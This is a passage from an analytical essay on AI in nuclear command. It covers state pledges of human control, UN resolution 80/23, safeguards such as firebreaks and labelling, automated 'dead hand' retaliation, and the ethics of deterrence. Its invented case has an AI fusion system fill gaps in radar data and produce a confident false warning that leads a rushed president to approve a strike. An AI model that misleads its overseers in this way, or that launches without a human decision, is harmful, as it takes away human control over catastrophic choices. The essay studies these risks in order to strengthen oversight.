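| June 2022 | United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Unclear |
| August 2022 | France, UK, US | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Yes, if "critical" |
| October 2022 | United States | A person kept "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Yes, if "critical" |
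| September 2024 | Pakistan, France, UK, US and others | Much the same as August 2022, in a document from a summit in South Korea | Yes, if "critical" |
| November 2024 | China, US | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No |
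| May 2026 | Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | Unclear |
| May 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |

The United States made its October 2022 promise in the Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy. The promise includes the word "informing", so it seems to cover warning and advice as well as the launch. President Biden's joint statement with China's leader, Xi Jinping, two years later covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress also chose narrower wording in the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, which requires "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. Su and colleagues point out that states have not yet specified which actions are "critical" enough to be reserved for humans.

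These policies can also change. Saalman regards China's 2025 wording as a return to vaguer language, since "relevant weapons systems" need not mean nuclear ones. She adds that American policy became harder to judge because the Trump administration published no official nuclear posture review in 2025, although it reaffirmed its commitment to keeping a human in the loop the following May.

Rival governments describe accountability in similar terms. China wrote in 2025 that human beings must "take the ultimate responsibility", and Russia told the UN in December 2024 that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. But in the same comment Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define it. Without a standard of this kind, a government could make a leader responsible for a decision that the leader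 had little chance to understand.

### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted for the first time on the risks of AI in nuclear command. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed the resolution. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). No nuclear-armed state supported it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

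In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, which is broader than control of the launch decision alone. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this control into practice and ensure that AI will not "autonomously initiate" decisions on nuclear use. The resolution is not legally binding.

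Several governments that had promised human control refused to vote for a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) set out their reasons in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the issue among themselves before the Assembly did. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text ignored the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the text covered too few risks and overlooked differences in how states run their command systems and how much they disclose.

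The complaint about benefits is partly accurate. The Assembly mentioned opportunities for AI in disarmament and risk reduction, but not in improving warning or advice. A government that believes AI could prevent a false alarm has a reason to want that in the text. It is less clear why the omission should outweigh a demand for human control that the same government says it already meets. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid even non-binding expectations about their conduct.

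Russia's objection would be more persuasive if the nuclear-armed states were holding the discussion Russia wanted to come first. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle.

A scenario from Lin supports Pakistan's point about the range of risks. In it, an AI system has authority to attack satellites with non-nuclear weapons. If those satellites also served the other side's nuclear forces, that side might fear a nuclear attack, even though neither country had put AI into its nuclear command.

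The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. In 2025, its disarmament committee did not vote until 6 November (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), so a vote on any successor resolution would normally come late in the autumn.

A separate resolution on military AI in general led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that most of the discussion concerned conventional war, although many participants insisted that humans must make decisions about nuclear use. Kimball considers the talks inconclusive. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but had voted against this one, saying that it risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology".

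### How an AI-made warning can satisfy the promises

In the invented case, the American government kept its promises, since people were in the loop both for informing the decision and for making it. But all their information about the supposed attack had passed through the fusion system.

Lin describes a more extreme version, in which software handles everything from the raw sensor data to a confident recommendation, and no human takes part until the leader reads it. This technically keeps a human in the loop, but the leader has nothing to compare the recommendation with. The leader may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. How often people show this bias is a question for experiments, but even a very sceptical leader would need another source of information.

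Lin does not conclude that governments should keep AI out of nuclear forces. He proposes five principles for deciding where to use it:

1. Humans remain the most important element of nuclear command and control, and terms such as "meaningful human control" describe their role better than "in the loop" does.
2. The risks of AI depend on a country's nuclear posture, which includes its weapons, command arrangements, doctrine and priorities.
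3. Countries are unlikely to agree on limits to AI in this area, because they could not verify them.
4. Each country can still reduce the risks from its own AI by restraining itself.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control over nuclear weapons.

Nuclear posture matters a great deal in the invented case. If the United States had already given up its land-based missiles, the planning aid's main reason for a strike would not have applied, and the same false warning would have put far less pressure on the president. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give them up.

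His example of AI that strengthens control is the screening of people who work with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon checks them continuously for signs of unreliability, such as criminal conduct or drug misuse, and AI could flag information for a person to review. It could also recognise authorised staff by how they walk.

To help governments restrain themselves, Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. He thinks nobody can add them up on a single scale, but the more of them an application meets, the more sense it makes. The planning aid in the invented case does badly:

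| Condition | Does the planning aid meet it? |
|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | No, they could start a nuclear war |
| Companies are developing something similar | Only in part: language models are common, but advice on nuclear strikes is not |
| People have time to review the output | No, the president had three minutes |
| People can check the output against known facts | No, there is no record of correct nuclear decisions |
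| The rest of the system works without it | Yes, the president could use the black book alone |
| Somebody can limit the damage if it fails | No, nobody can recall a missile |

Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out would meet Lin's conditions much better, and so would a program that helps choose targets months before any crisis. The conditions therefore allow many uses of AI in nuclear forces, but they count against the uses a leader would rely on most in the last few minutes before a decision.

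### Proposals to make human control operational

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for control over AI advice. Leaders must know which assessments come from AI, be able to challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. The president in the invented case had the authority but very little time. No one on the call could challenge the radar track, because nobody on duty knew that the system had calculated it from satellite data.

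A label on that track might have prevented the strike. Labels are harder to apply to the rest of a briefing, since AI may have helped with an intelligence summary long before it reached the president. If every page carried the same label, leaders would learn to ignore it. A more useful label would describe what the software had done, such as filling a gap in the radar data.

The same commentary supports fail-safe reviews, in which a government repeatedly tests its safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised launches as it adds AI. Reviewers would check whether bad data could corrupt the output, whether people could override the system and whether responsibility was clearly assigned. Such a review could have found the engineer's report on the gap-filling feature two years before the crisis. It would also have made somebody answerable for fixing the fault, whatever share of the blame later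 fell on the president.

Kimball proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers that stop a command system from moving towards nuclear use without human approval. He would keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. This would prevent a machine from launching by itself, but it would not have helped in the invented case, where the president approved the strike. Kimball also wants to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, whether in advance or during a war. That ban would probably have removed the planning aid but left the false warning on the display.

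Changes that give leaders more time might have helped more. Kimball wants states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, and the European Leadership Network supports de-alerting, which means keeping weapons in a condition where they take longer to launch. If the president had expected to wait, he or she would have discovered the error when nothing had exploded by minute 30. A hotline could have let the adversary explain its conventional salvo, although an American president would have had reason to doubt an enemy's word during a war. The long-standing objection to waiting is that a real attack could destroy the land-based missiles.

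Some people want a treaty, and in July 2026 a gathering of Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others adopted the Rome Declaration, which calls for a ban on the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. Negotiators would have to agree on what "reckless" means, and governments have not even managed to define human control. Su and colleagues report that, in the debate over conventional autonomous weapons, the United Kingdom holds that the right degree of human involvement depends on the context, while the United States prefers to speak of human "judgment". Kimball notes that an early draft of an American-led declaration on military AI promised human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version did not.

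Verification may be an even greater obstacle. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but AI development happens indoors, and much of it is civilian. Lin argues that inspectors could not tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code running on it, and that a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". A government that kept to such an agreement would give up useful tools without knowing whether its adversary had done the same.

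Less ambitious agreements could still be useful. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they do to reduce the risks. The European Leadership Network suggests that states hold voluntary exchanges on the principles of human control and give advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. These measures could show where governments mean different things by the same promise, though they would not prove that a state was telling the truth.

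Many of the safeguards do not depend on an adversary's honesty. The United States would benefit from finding a fault in its warning software even if Russia and China never looked for one in theirs. This argument is weaker for measures that slow decisions. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind could push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces. A government with that fear may be reluctant to give its leader more time to decide if it thinks a rival is preparing to act faster.

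## The view that automated retaliation can be justified

Automated retaliation means a system built to launch nuclear weapons after an attack without a new human decision. A government might want one if it fears its leader will have too little time to decide, though it could instead try to slow the crisis down. The few defenders of automated retaliation argue that an adversary who is certain of nuclear retaliation will not attack, so the system would probably never have to launch.

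### The strategic case

Deterrence weakens if an adversary thinks it can prevent retaliation. It might hope to kill the president and every successor before anyone gives an order, which strategists call decapitation, or to land its weapons before the president has decided how to respond.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, are mainly concerned that a president might have six minutes at most to make a decision. Russia and China are developing hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at five times the speed of sound, and the paper quotes an engineer who says that one might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take winding routes, so radar may not detect them until late.

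Their solution is for the president to decide in peacetime which response should follow each kind of attack. In a crisis, an AI system would detect the attack, choose among the responses the president had already approved and direct the launch. Lowther and McGiffin say only that the United States "may need" such a system, and they discuss three alternatives:

- It could make its forces better able to survive, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, and retaliate later. This would mean accepting many American deaths in the first strike.
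- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, which they call "antithetical to American values".
- It could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had equally little time and might agree to arms control. One refusal, perhaps from China, would defeat the plan.

They also admit that AI often fails and that nobody can train a system on repeated nuclear wars the way engineers trained a program on repeated games of Go.

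O'Brien (2019) replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?*, that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". The six-minute limit matters much less if American submarines can retaliate after the attack. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the United States has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders. He thinks removing people from the decision would add substantial risk for very little benefit.

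McGuire is less confident about the submarines themselves. He expects AI to get better at detecting their faint traces in sensor data, and doubts that the submarines can stay hidden for decades. If he is right, the case for automation will get stronger. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist writing in the Texas National Security Review, expects that, in general, the less confident states are that they could strike back after an attack, the more likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways.

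### Perimeter and the doomsday machine

The Soviet Union built the best-known system of this type during the Cold War. It was called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

1. Somebody switched the system on. According to Lowther and McGiffin, this was meant only for an exceptional case in which Soviet leaders feared losing control of their forces.
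2. Sensors measuring radiation, ground tremors and air pressure searched for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Accounts differ on how much discretion Perimeter left to a person at the last step. Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter semiautonomous because the official in the bunker held the authority to launch. Lowther and McGiffin, citing David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describe it as "ultrafast and automated" once Soviet leaders had given the order. If the official could refuse, Perimeter was closer to delegation than to automated retaliation. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority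 in some circumstances.

Perimeter's present condition is also uncertain. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said in an interview that it still works and that Russia has improved it. He may be right, but Russia benefits if other countries believe him, and outsiders cannot inspect the system.

Perimeter and the American proposal also have different triggers. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, while Lowther and McGiffin's system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack. In the invented case, their system might have launched at minute 10, when the confidence reading reached 97 per cent. A system like Perimeter would not have launched, because no warhead had exploded and the president was still on the line.

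In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn described the most extreme form of automated retaliation. His "doomsday machine" was a computer connected to enough bombs to destroy all human life, and it would set them off if it detected a forbidden attack. Bribes and threats could not stop it, and no attacker could hope to survive. Kahn thought it might deter extremely well but rejected it because a single failure would kill everyone and no one could intervene. A defender of automated retaliation therefore has to show that the system would limit the killing as well as make retaliation certain.

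### Kavka's paradox

Even a limited retaliation may be pointless by the time it happens. The attack it was supposed to prevent has already taken place, and killing civilians in the other country will not bring anyone back. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asks whether it can be right to intend such an act in order to prevent the attack. He considers a defender for whom four things are true:

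- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people, on condition that the attack happens, in order to prevent a terrible and unjust attack.
- This intention would very likely prevent it.
- The threatened harm is very large, but roughly equal to the harm of the attack or smaller.
- If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

The first condition rules out cases in which a bluff would work. Kavka thinks few real situations meet the condition, although writers on nuclear strategy often claim that only a sincere intention to retaliate will deter.

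He then assumes that when great harm and serious injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. It follows that the defender should form the intention to retaliate, even though carrying it out would be wrong.

This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which Kavka calls the wrongful intentions principle. A man who plans a murder is guilty even if his victim dies of a heart attack first. Kavka answers that most intentions matter because of the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention also affects what somebody else does, and if it succeeds, the wrongful act never takes place.

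A rational and morally good defender cannot form the intention to retaliate, because they already know that the reasons against retaliating will be conclusive. To deter the attack, they would have to become morally worse, perhaps by learning to care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka concludes that it could be right for a good person to try to corrupt themselves.

Philosophers have tried to avoid Kavka's paradox in two ways. According to Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions*, Anthony Kenny holds that because using nuclear weapons is impermissible, so is intending or threatening to use them. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan considers this probably the most widely accepted moral objection to nuclear deterrence. He rejects it but opposes deterrence for other reasons. David Gauthier argues instead that if forming the intention to retaliate is right, so is carrying it out. David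 Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, sides with Kavka and accepts the paradox.

### What changes when a machine retaliates

Kavka mentions that a defender can delegate retaliation to someone eager to punish the attacker, or to a machine programmed to do it. A defender who uses a machine need not become a worse person. A president could install it, sincerely hope it never fires, and never have to give an order he or she knew to be wrong.

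The moral decision then comes earlier and belongs to other people as well. Leaders approve the system, engineers choose what will trigger it, officers switch it on and technicians keep it working. They have months to think, so they have less excuse for a bad decision than a president who has four minutes. Even if responsibility gaps exist in other cases, these people could hardly claim to be surprised if the system retaliated after a real attack, because that is its purpose.

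Later presidents share the responsibility, because each can leave the system on or shut it down. Kavka argues that it might be wrong for a partly corrupt defender to reform if doing so would remove the intention to retaliate that prevents an attack. A president who found the system repugnant could face a similar problem if shutting it down made war more likely.

One could reply that installing the machine is already wrong. A householder who rigs a shotgun to his front door cannot blame the gun when it kills a visitor. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking a killing, as when someone speeds to hospital with a sick passenger, from risking a deliberate killing, as when a mild young man joins a violent gang and may later murder someone. The machine does not fit neatly into either category. Nobody will decide to kill when the machine fires, but civilian deaths would be part of the plan and so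 could not count as an accident.

Kavka's assumption might still permit the machine if the chance of its firing were small enough. He recognises that this would be rejected by a strict follower of Kant, who believes people have a duty not to impose serious risks on the innocent, but he thinks an absolute ban on imposing risk is unreasonable. People do impose small risks on strangers in ordinary life, for example by driving. But pedestrians also benefit from roads, while civilians near a foreign missile base would bear the risk of retaliation mainly to protect people in another country.

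An appeal to self-defence does not remove this difficulty. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, bases the right of self-defence on a principle of fairness that applies when a person's own wrongful conduct forces somebody else to choose between harming him and suffering harm. That principle could justify a threat against the leaders who order an attack, but it does not cover the children who live near their missile bases, because they have not forced anyone to make that choice.

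The machine also removes a chance to do the right thing after deterrence has failed. By Kavka's fourth condition, retaliation would then be wrong, and a human being might recognise this and hold fire. The machine would go ahead. Some invented numbers show what a defender of automation has to establish:

| | A person decides | A machine retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
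| Deaths in the attack | 100 million | 100 million |
| Chance of retaliation after it | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Deaths from retaliation, if it happens | 100 million | 100 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 150,000 | 100,000 |

On these figures, the machine saves an average of 50,000 lives a year, provided that it never launches by mistake. Suppose a mistaken launch killed 100 million people and provoked a counterattack that killed another 100 million. If the machine added more than a 1 in 4,000 yearly chance of such a mistake, it would, on average, cause more deaths than it prevented. No test could establish a failure rate that low for a system that has never faced a real attack.

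The people who install the software can also build their own fears into it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression, and the resulting bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

An override would let people stop a mistaken launch, but it would also bring back Kavka's problem. After a real attack, whoever held the override would have to decide whether to let the machine kill civilians for no good purpose. An adversary who knew about the override could hope that this person would stop the launch.

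### An experiment on automated threats

The defence of automation assumes that people find a threat more believable when a machine, rather than a leader, would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament (MPs). Everyone read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin warns NATO not to attack his forces with missiles or strike aircraft, but does not mention nuclear weapons.

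Participants then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO crossed this line. In one form of the threat, people kept control of the weapons, while in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was on. Each member of the public read one form, while the MPs read both in random order.

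The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control:

| | 800 adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |
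| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first group, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent under the human one. The researchers then made the test harder by removing a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, and used this milder wording for the second group and the MPs.

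The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not the explicit threat was automated, but they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when facing a computer they could not bargain with. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

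Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first group, 35 per cent thought Russian nuclear use likely after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit threat, automated or not. Explicit threats also made the public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending. Automation did not add significantly to either effect.

These results give Lowther and McGiffin only limited support. They come from survey answers, and the scenario did not test whether automation would deter a nuclear attack on Russia. Kavka's argument also applies to someone trying to prevent a grave injustice, but in the scenario Russia is the aggressor and Putin's threat protects its invasion. If automation makes threats more believable, invaders can use it as easily as defenders.

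### Orlando's case for human error

In *Salvific User Error*, published in the April–May 2026 issue of *Survival*, the political scientist Nathan Orlando argues that departures from procedure have helped to prevent nuclear war. The Russian-language outlet RTVI summarises his argument. Orlando accepts that a dead hand offers certainty, since the strike would go ahead even if part of the command system failed. But he thinks that human doubt, fear and caution keep deterrence stable, because they give people a reason to stop and reconsider.

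In one of Orlando's examples, from 5 October 1960, a radar station in Greenland warned NORAD of a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Before NORAD told the president, the station reported that its signals had bounced off the moon as it rose over Norway. Orlando's other main example is Petrov, who did not report the false warning of 1983 to his superiors.

Only Petrov clearly departed from procedure. In 1960, people appear to have checked a strange reading, as a good procedure would require. Both cases are strong evidence against a system that launches on a warning, since a reading of 99.9 per cent is higher than the one that persuaded the president in the invented case. They are much weaker evidence against a design like Perimeter, because neither false alarm involved a nuclear explosion or a broken link to the leadership.

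Near misses also show only how officers respond to false warnings. An officer who is free to ignore a false warning is also free to ignore a true one, and no real nuclear attack has tested how often officers would do so. Orlando can reply that wrongly launching is much worse than wrongly hesitating, because it starts a nuclear war, while a country that hesitates may still be able to retaliate later.

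Orlando doubts that anyone could guarantee compliance with a ban on AI launch decisions, and he concedes that this uncertainty may strengthen deterrence. An attacker who suspects that retaliation will be automatic, and free of human conscience, is less likely to attack. He compares this to the "madman theory", the idea that a leader who seems irrational makes more frightening threats.

But a rival may suspect that a government has automated retaliation even if it hasn't, so the government could get some of this benefit by refusing to say how its system works, without the risk of a mistaken launch. However, it would have to be vaguer about its promise of human control, and a rival that assumed the worst might build its own automated system.

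## The view that human control cannot make nuclear use right

People who want to abolish nuclear weapons agree that a machine should not launch them, but deny that a human decision would make a launch acceptable. Their argument has four steps:

1. An attack is wrong if it violates the just war principle of discrimination or that of proportionality.
2. Almost any use of nuclear weapons would violate at least one of them.
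3. Putting a person in charge of the decision does not change what the weapons do.
4. So a launch that a person orders is almost always wrong, as it would be if a machine ordered it.

If Asaro and Heyns are right that a machine's decision violates the victims' dignity, a launch decided by a machine involves a wrong that a launch ordered by a human does not. The human order would still kill the same civilians.

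### Whether any nuclear strike could be just

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Many just war theorists test that step with the doctrine of double effect, which allows an attack on a military target to harm civilians as a foreseen side effect. The attacker must not intend the harm, either as a goal or as a means, and the harm must not be excessive. Bombing a city to frighten its government into surrender fails the first condition because the deaths are the means. A strike on a missile base can meet that condition, but it must also be proportionate.

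Even if the warning in the invented case had been true, the strike might not have been proportionate. It could have stopped only the missiles the adversary had held back, not those already in flight. To justify several hundred thousand deaths, the president would have needed good reason to think that destroying the remaining missiles would save enough lives, and that the adversary would not fire them as soon as it detected the strike. Attacks on missile silos also tend to use explosions at or near ground level, which produce much more local fallout than explosions high in the air.

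Smaller strikes are harder for abolitionists to rule out. The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, quotes the British government's examples of a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area. Such an attack might kill few civilians. But the judges observed that no state defending limited strikes had specified the circumstances that would justify one, or shown that it would not lead to all-out nuclear war. A judgement of proportionality should include that risk, since an attack on warships may start a war that destroys cities. The British examples show that a discriminate nuclear strike is conceivable, but they do little to justify the strikes with hundreds of warheads that are also among a president's options.

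### The 1996 advisory opinion

The UN General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court's advisory opinion, which is not binding, gave six answers:

| Answer | Vote |
|---|---|
| No international law specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No international law bans it comprehensively and universally | 11 to 3 |
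| It is unlawful if it breaks the UN Charter's rules on force and self-defence | Unanimous |
| It should also comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| It would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot decide about an extreme case of self-defence | 7 to 7, with the president's casting vote |
| States must pursue and conclude negotiations on complete nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

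Three of the seven judges who voted against the fifth answer had also voted against the second, so they probably considered the fifth too lenient. The tied vote therefore does not mean that all seven thought nuclear weapons lawful.

The judges found nuclear use "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict, but could not be certain that every use would break it. They also considered each state's right to survival and the long practice of deterrence. They therefore left open whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons would be lawful in extreme self-defence, "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake".

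The Court left this question undecided and did not create an exception to the rule. It did not say whether a state's survival means the survival of its government, its independence or most of its people. Its reasoning concerns a state protecting its own survival, but its formal answer refers only to "a State", so it is unclear whether a country could use nuclear weapons to save an ally.

Lawyers can also read the judges' uncertainty as doubt about whether any nuclear strike could comply with the law of armed conflict, or about whether a threat to survival could excuse a strike that did not. The first reading better fits the judges' description of that law's fundamental rules as "intransgressible". Walzer defends a moral counterpart of the second in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), arguing that leaders may override the rights of innocent people in a "supreme emergency", when their whole community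 faces destruction.

The president in the hypothetical case would struggle to apply either reading, because the display showed an attack on missile fields, which could have killed a great many Americans without destroying the country.

### Use, threat and possession

The claim that using nuclear weapons is wrong does not by itself establish that threatening to use them or owning them is wrong. The Court said that if a use of force would be unlawful, so is a threat to carry it out. In ethics the link between use and threat is disputed, since Kavka accepts that it can be right to intend a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out.

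The judges did not extend this reasoning to possession. They accepted that owning nuclear weapons may suggest a readiness to use them, and that deterrence needs a credible intention to do so. But they held that the lawfulness of a threat depends on what use the state has in mind, and declined to rule on the "policy of deterrence" as such. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a campaigners' factsheet, overstates the opinion by saying the court ruled that the weapons themselves are "generally illegal".

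States that wanted a clearer rule adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, and it came into force in January 2021. It bans developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, says it also creates duties to help victims and repair environmental damage (Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026)).

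The treaty makes no exception for a state whose survival is at stake, but it binds only the countries that join. It had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined. The non-members include Russia and the United States, which hold more than 80 per cent of the world's warheads, and the other NATO members (ABC Color's *Guterres alerta de aumento de riesgo nuclear* (2026)).

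The Holy See was one of the first to ratify the treaty, and its own teaching has grown stricter since 1982, when John Paul II told the UN that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. In November 2017, Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as the threat to use them, and two years later he called possession immoral during a visit to Hiroshima. One explanation for the change is that John Paul's acceptance was conditional, and deterrence does not meet his condition if governments treat it as permanent. Leo XIV recalled the Church's support for nuclear disarmament when he presented his encyclical on AI, according to Vatican News' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* (2026).

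There are two main arguments against possessing nuclear weapons. The argument from intention is that a state that trains crews and prepares target lists is already planning to kill civilians if certain events occur. The argument from risk is that even a government that never meant to use its weapons could have an accident, misread a warning or hand the arsenal to a more reckless successor. Only the argument from risk applies to a state that is purely bluffing.

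### What talk of human control can hide

On this view, those who keep the weapons ready bear the chief responsibility for a wrongful launch. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) calls it particularly dangerous to keep missiles ready to fire within minutes of a warning. In the invented case, successive governments had years to take the missiles off alert. The president shares the responsibility, having also kept them on alert until that day.

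Promises of human control can then look like a way to make the practice respectable. Melissa Parke, ICAN's director, told the review conference that there is "no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability". She was talking about nuclear arsenals in general, but the objection also applies to promises about AI. A government can gain credit for keeping a human in the loop while it builds more warheads. The president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, asked the same conference to move from managing nuclear risks to eliminating the weapons that create them.

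A promise can improve a government's image and still be sincere, so the objection does not show that human control is worthless. Campaigners value human control too. Parke (2023) credited people who trusted their own judgement over their machines with averting past disasters. In *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, an editorial for disarmament campaigners, Bjertén and Varella (2025) welcomed resolution 80/23 as an important step. Abolitionists think human control makes a wrongful launch less likely but does not make it right. ICAN's *Emerging technologies and nuclear weapon risks* describes AI as adding to a risk that was already unacceptable.

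### The moral defence of deterrence

Defenders of deterrence usually start from a government's duty to protect its citizens. They argue that a government that cannot make its rivals give up nuclear weapons must deter their use. *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (Roberts, 2023) is a collection of essays by people who have mostly worked on nuclear policy. In it, Roberts complains that defenders of deterrence and abolitionists show little interest in each other's moral reasoning.

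One contributor, Michael May, who once directed the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, credits deterrence and the policies around it with preventing nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He adds that Western Europe, Japan and South Korea remained or became democratic under American protection. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) concedes that fear of nuclear war helped to preserve some stability, but calls permanent dependence on that fear a "reckless gamble".

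May does not think deterrence is moral just because it succeeds. Deterrence holds the adversary's whole population hostage and exposes one's own to the same danger. It also forces each side to consider the other's security, because an adversary that cannot accept the arrangement may break it. May sees a small amount of morality in this, but concludes that deterrence "by itself cannot be considered moral" unless it is part of a wider effort to make everyone secure.

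Nuclear ethicists also draw on the sociologist Max Weber. In a 1919 lecture, Weber contrasted an ethic of conviction, in which people act on principle whatever the consequences, with an ethic of responsibility, in which politicians answer for the foreseeable results of their actions. Those results include how other people, with all their faults, are likely to respond. Under the ethic of responsibility, a leader who disarmed on principle while a rival stayed armed would share responsibility if the rival then used its advantage to conquer or blackmail the country. In Roberts's collection, the French diplomat Mélanie Rosselet examines the dilemmas of disarmament from this perspective.

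It is hard for any state to disarm first. May recounts that in 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control nuclear energy and that states then destroy their bombs. The United States would have kept its own until the authority was working, and the Soviet Union rejected both that condition and the proposed inspections. But abolition does not require one country to disarm alone. The Court recognised a duty to negotiate disarmament under strict international control.

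Under Weber's standard, leaders are also responsible for the results of keeping the weapons. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African president of the review conference, said the idea of keeping them forever without their ever being used "defies credibility". The strength of his claim depends on the yearly risk. For example, a hypothetical constant risk of 1 per cent a year would mean about a 63 per cent chance of at least one nuclear use in a century, while 0.1 per cent a year would mean about a 10 per cent chance.

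A defender of deterrence can answer that the risk need not stay constant. If it began at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the chance of any future nuclear use would be only about 18 per cent. Nobody knows the true figures, and a fair comparison would also have to count the conventional wars that deterrence may have prevented. Weber's ethic requires leaders to weigh these consequences but does not provide the missing estimates. Even so, it puts pressure on defenders of deterrence to show that the risk is falling.

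### Duties while the weapons exist

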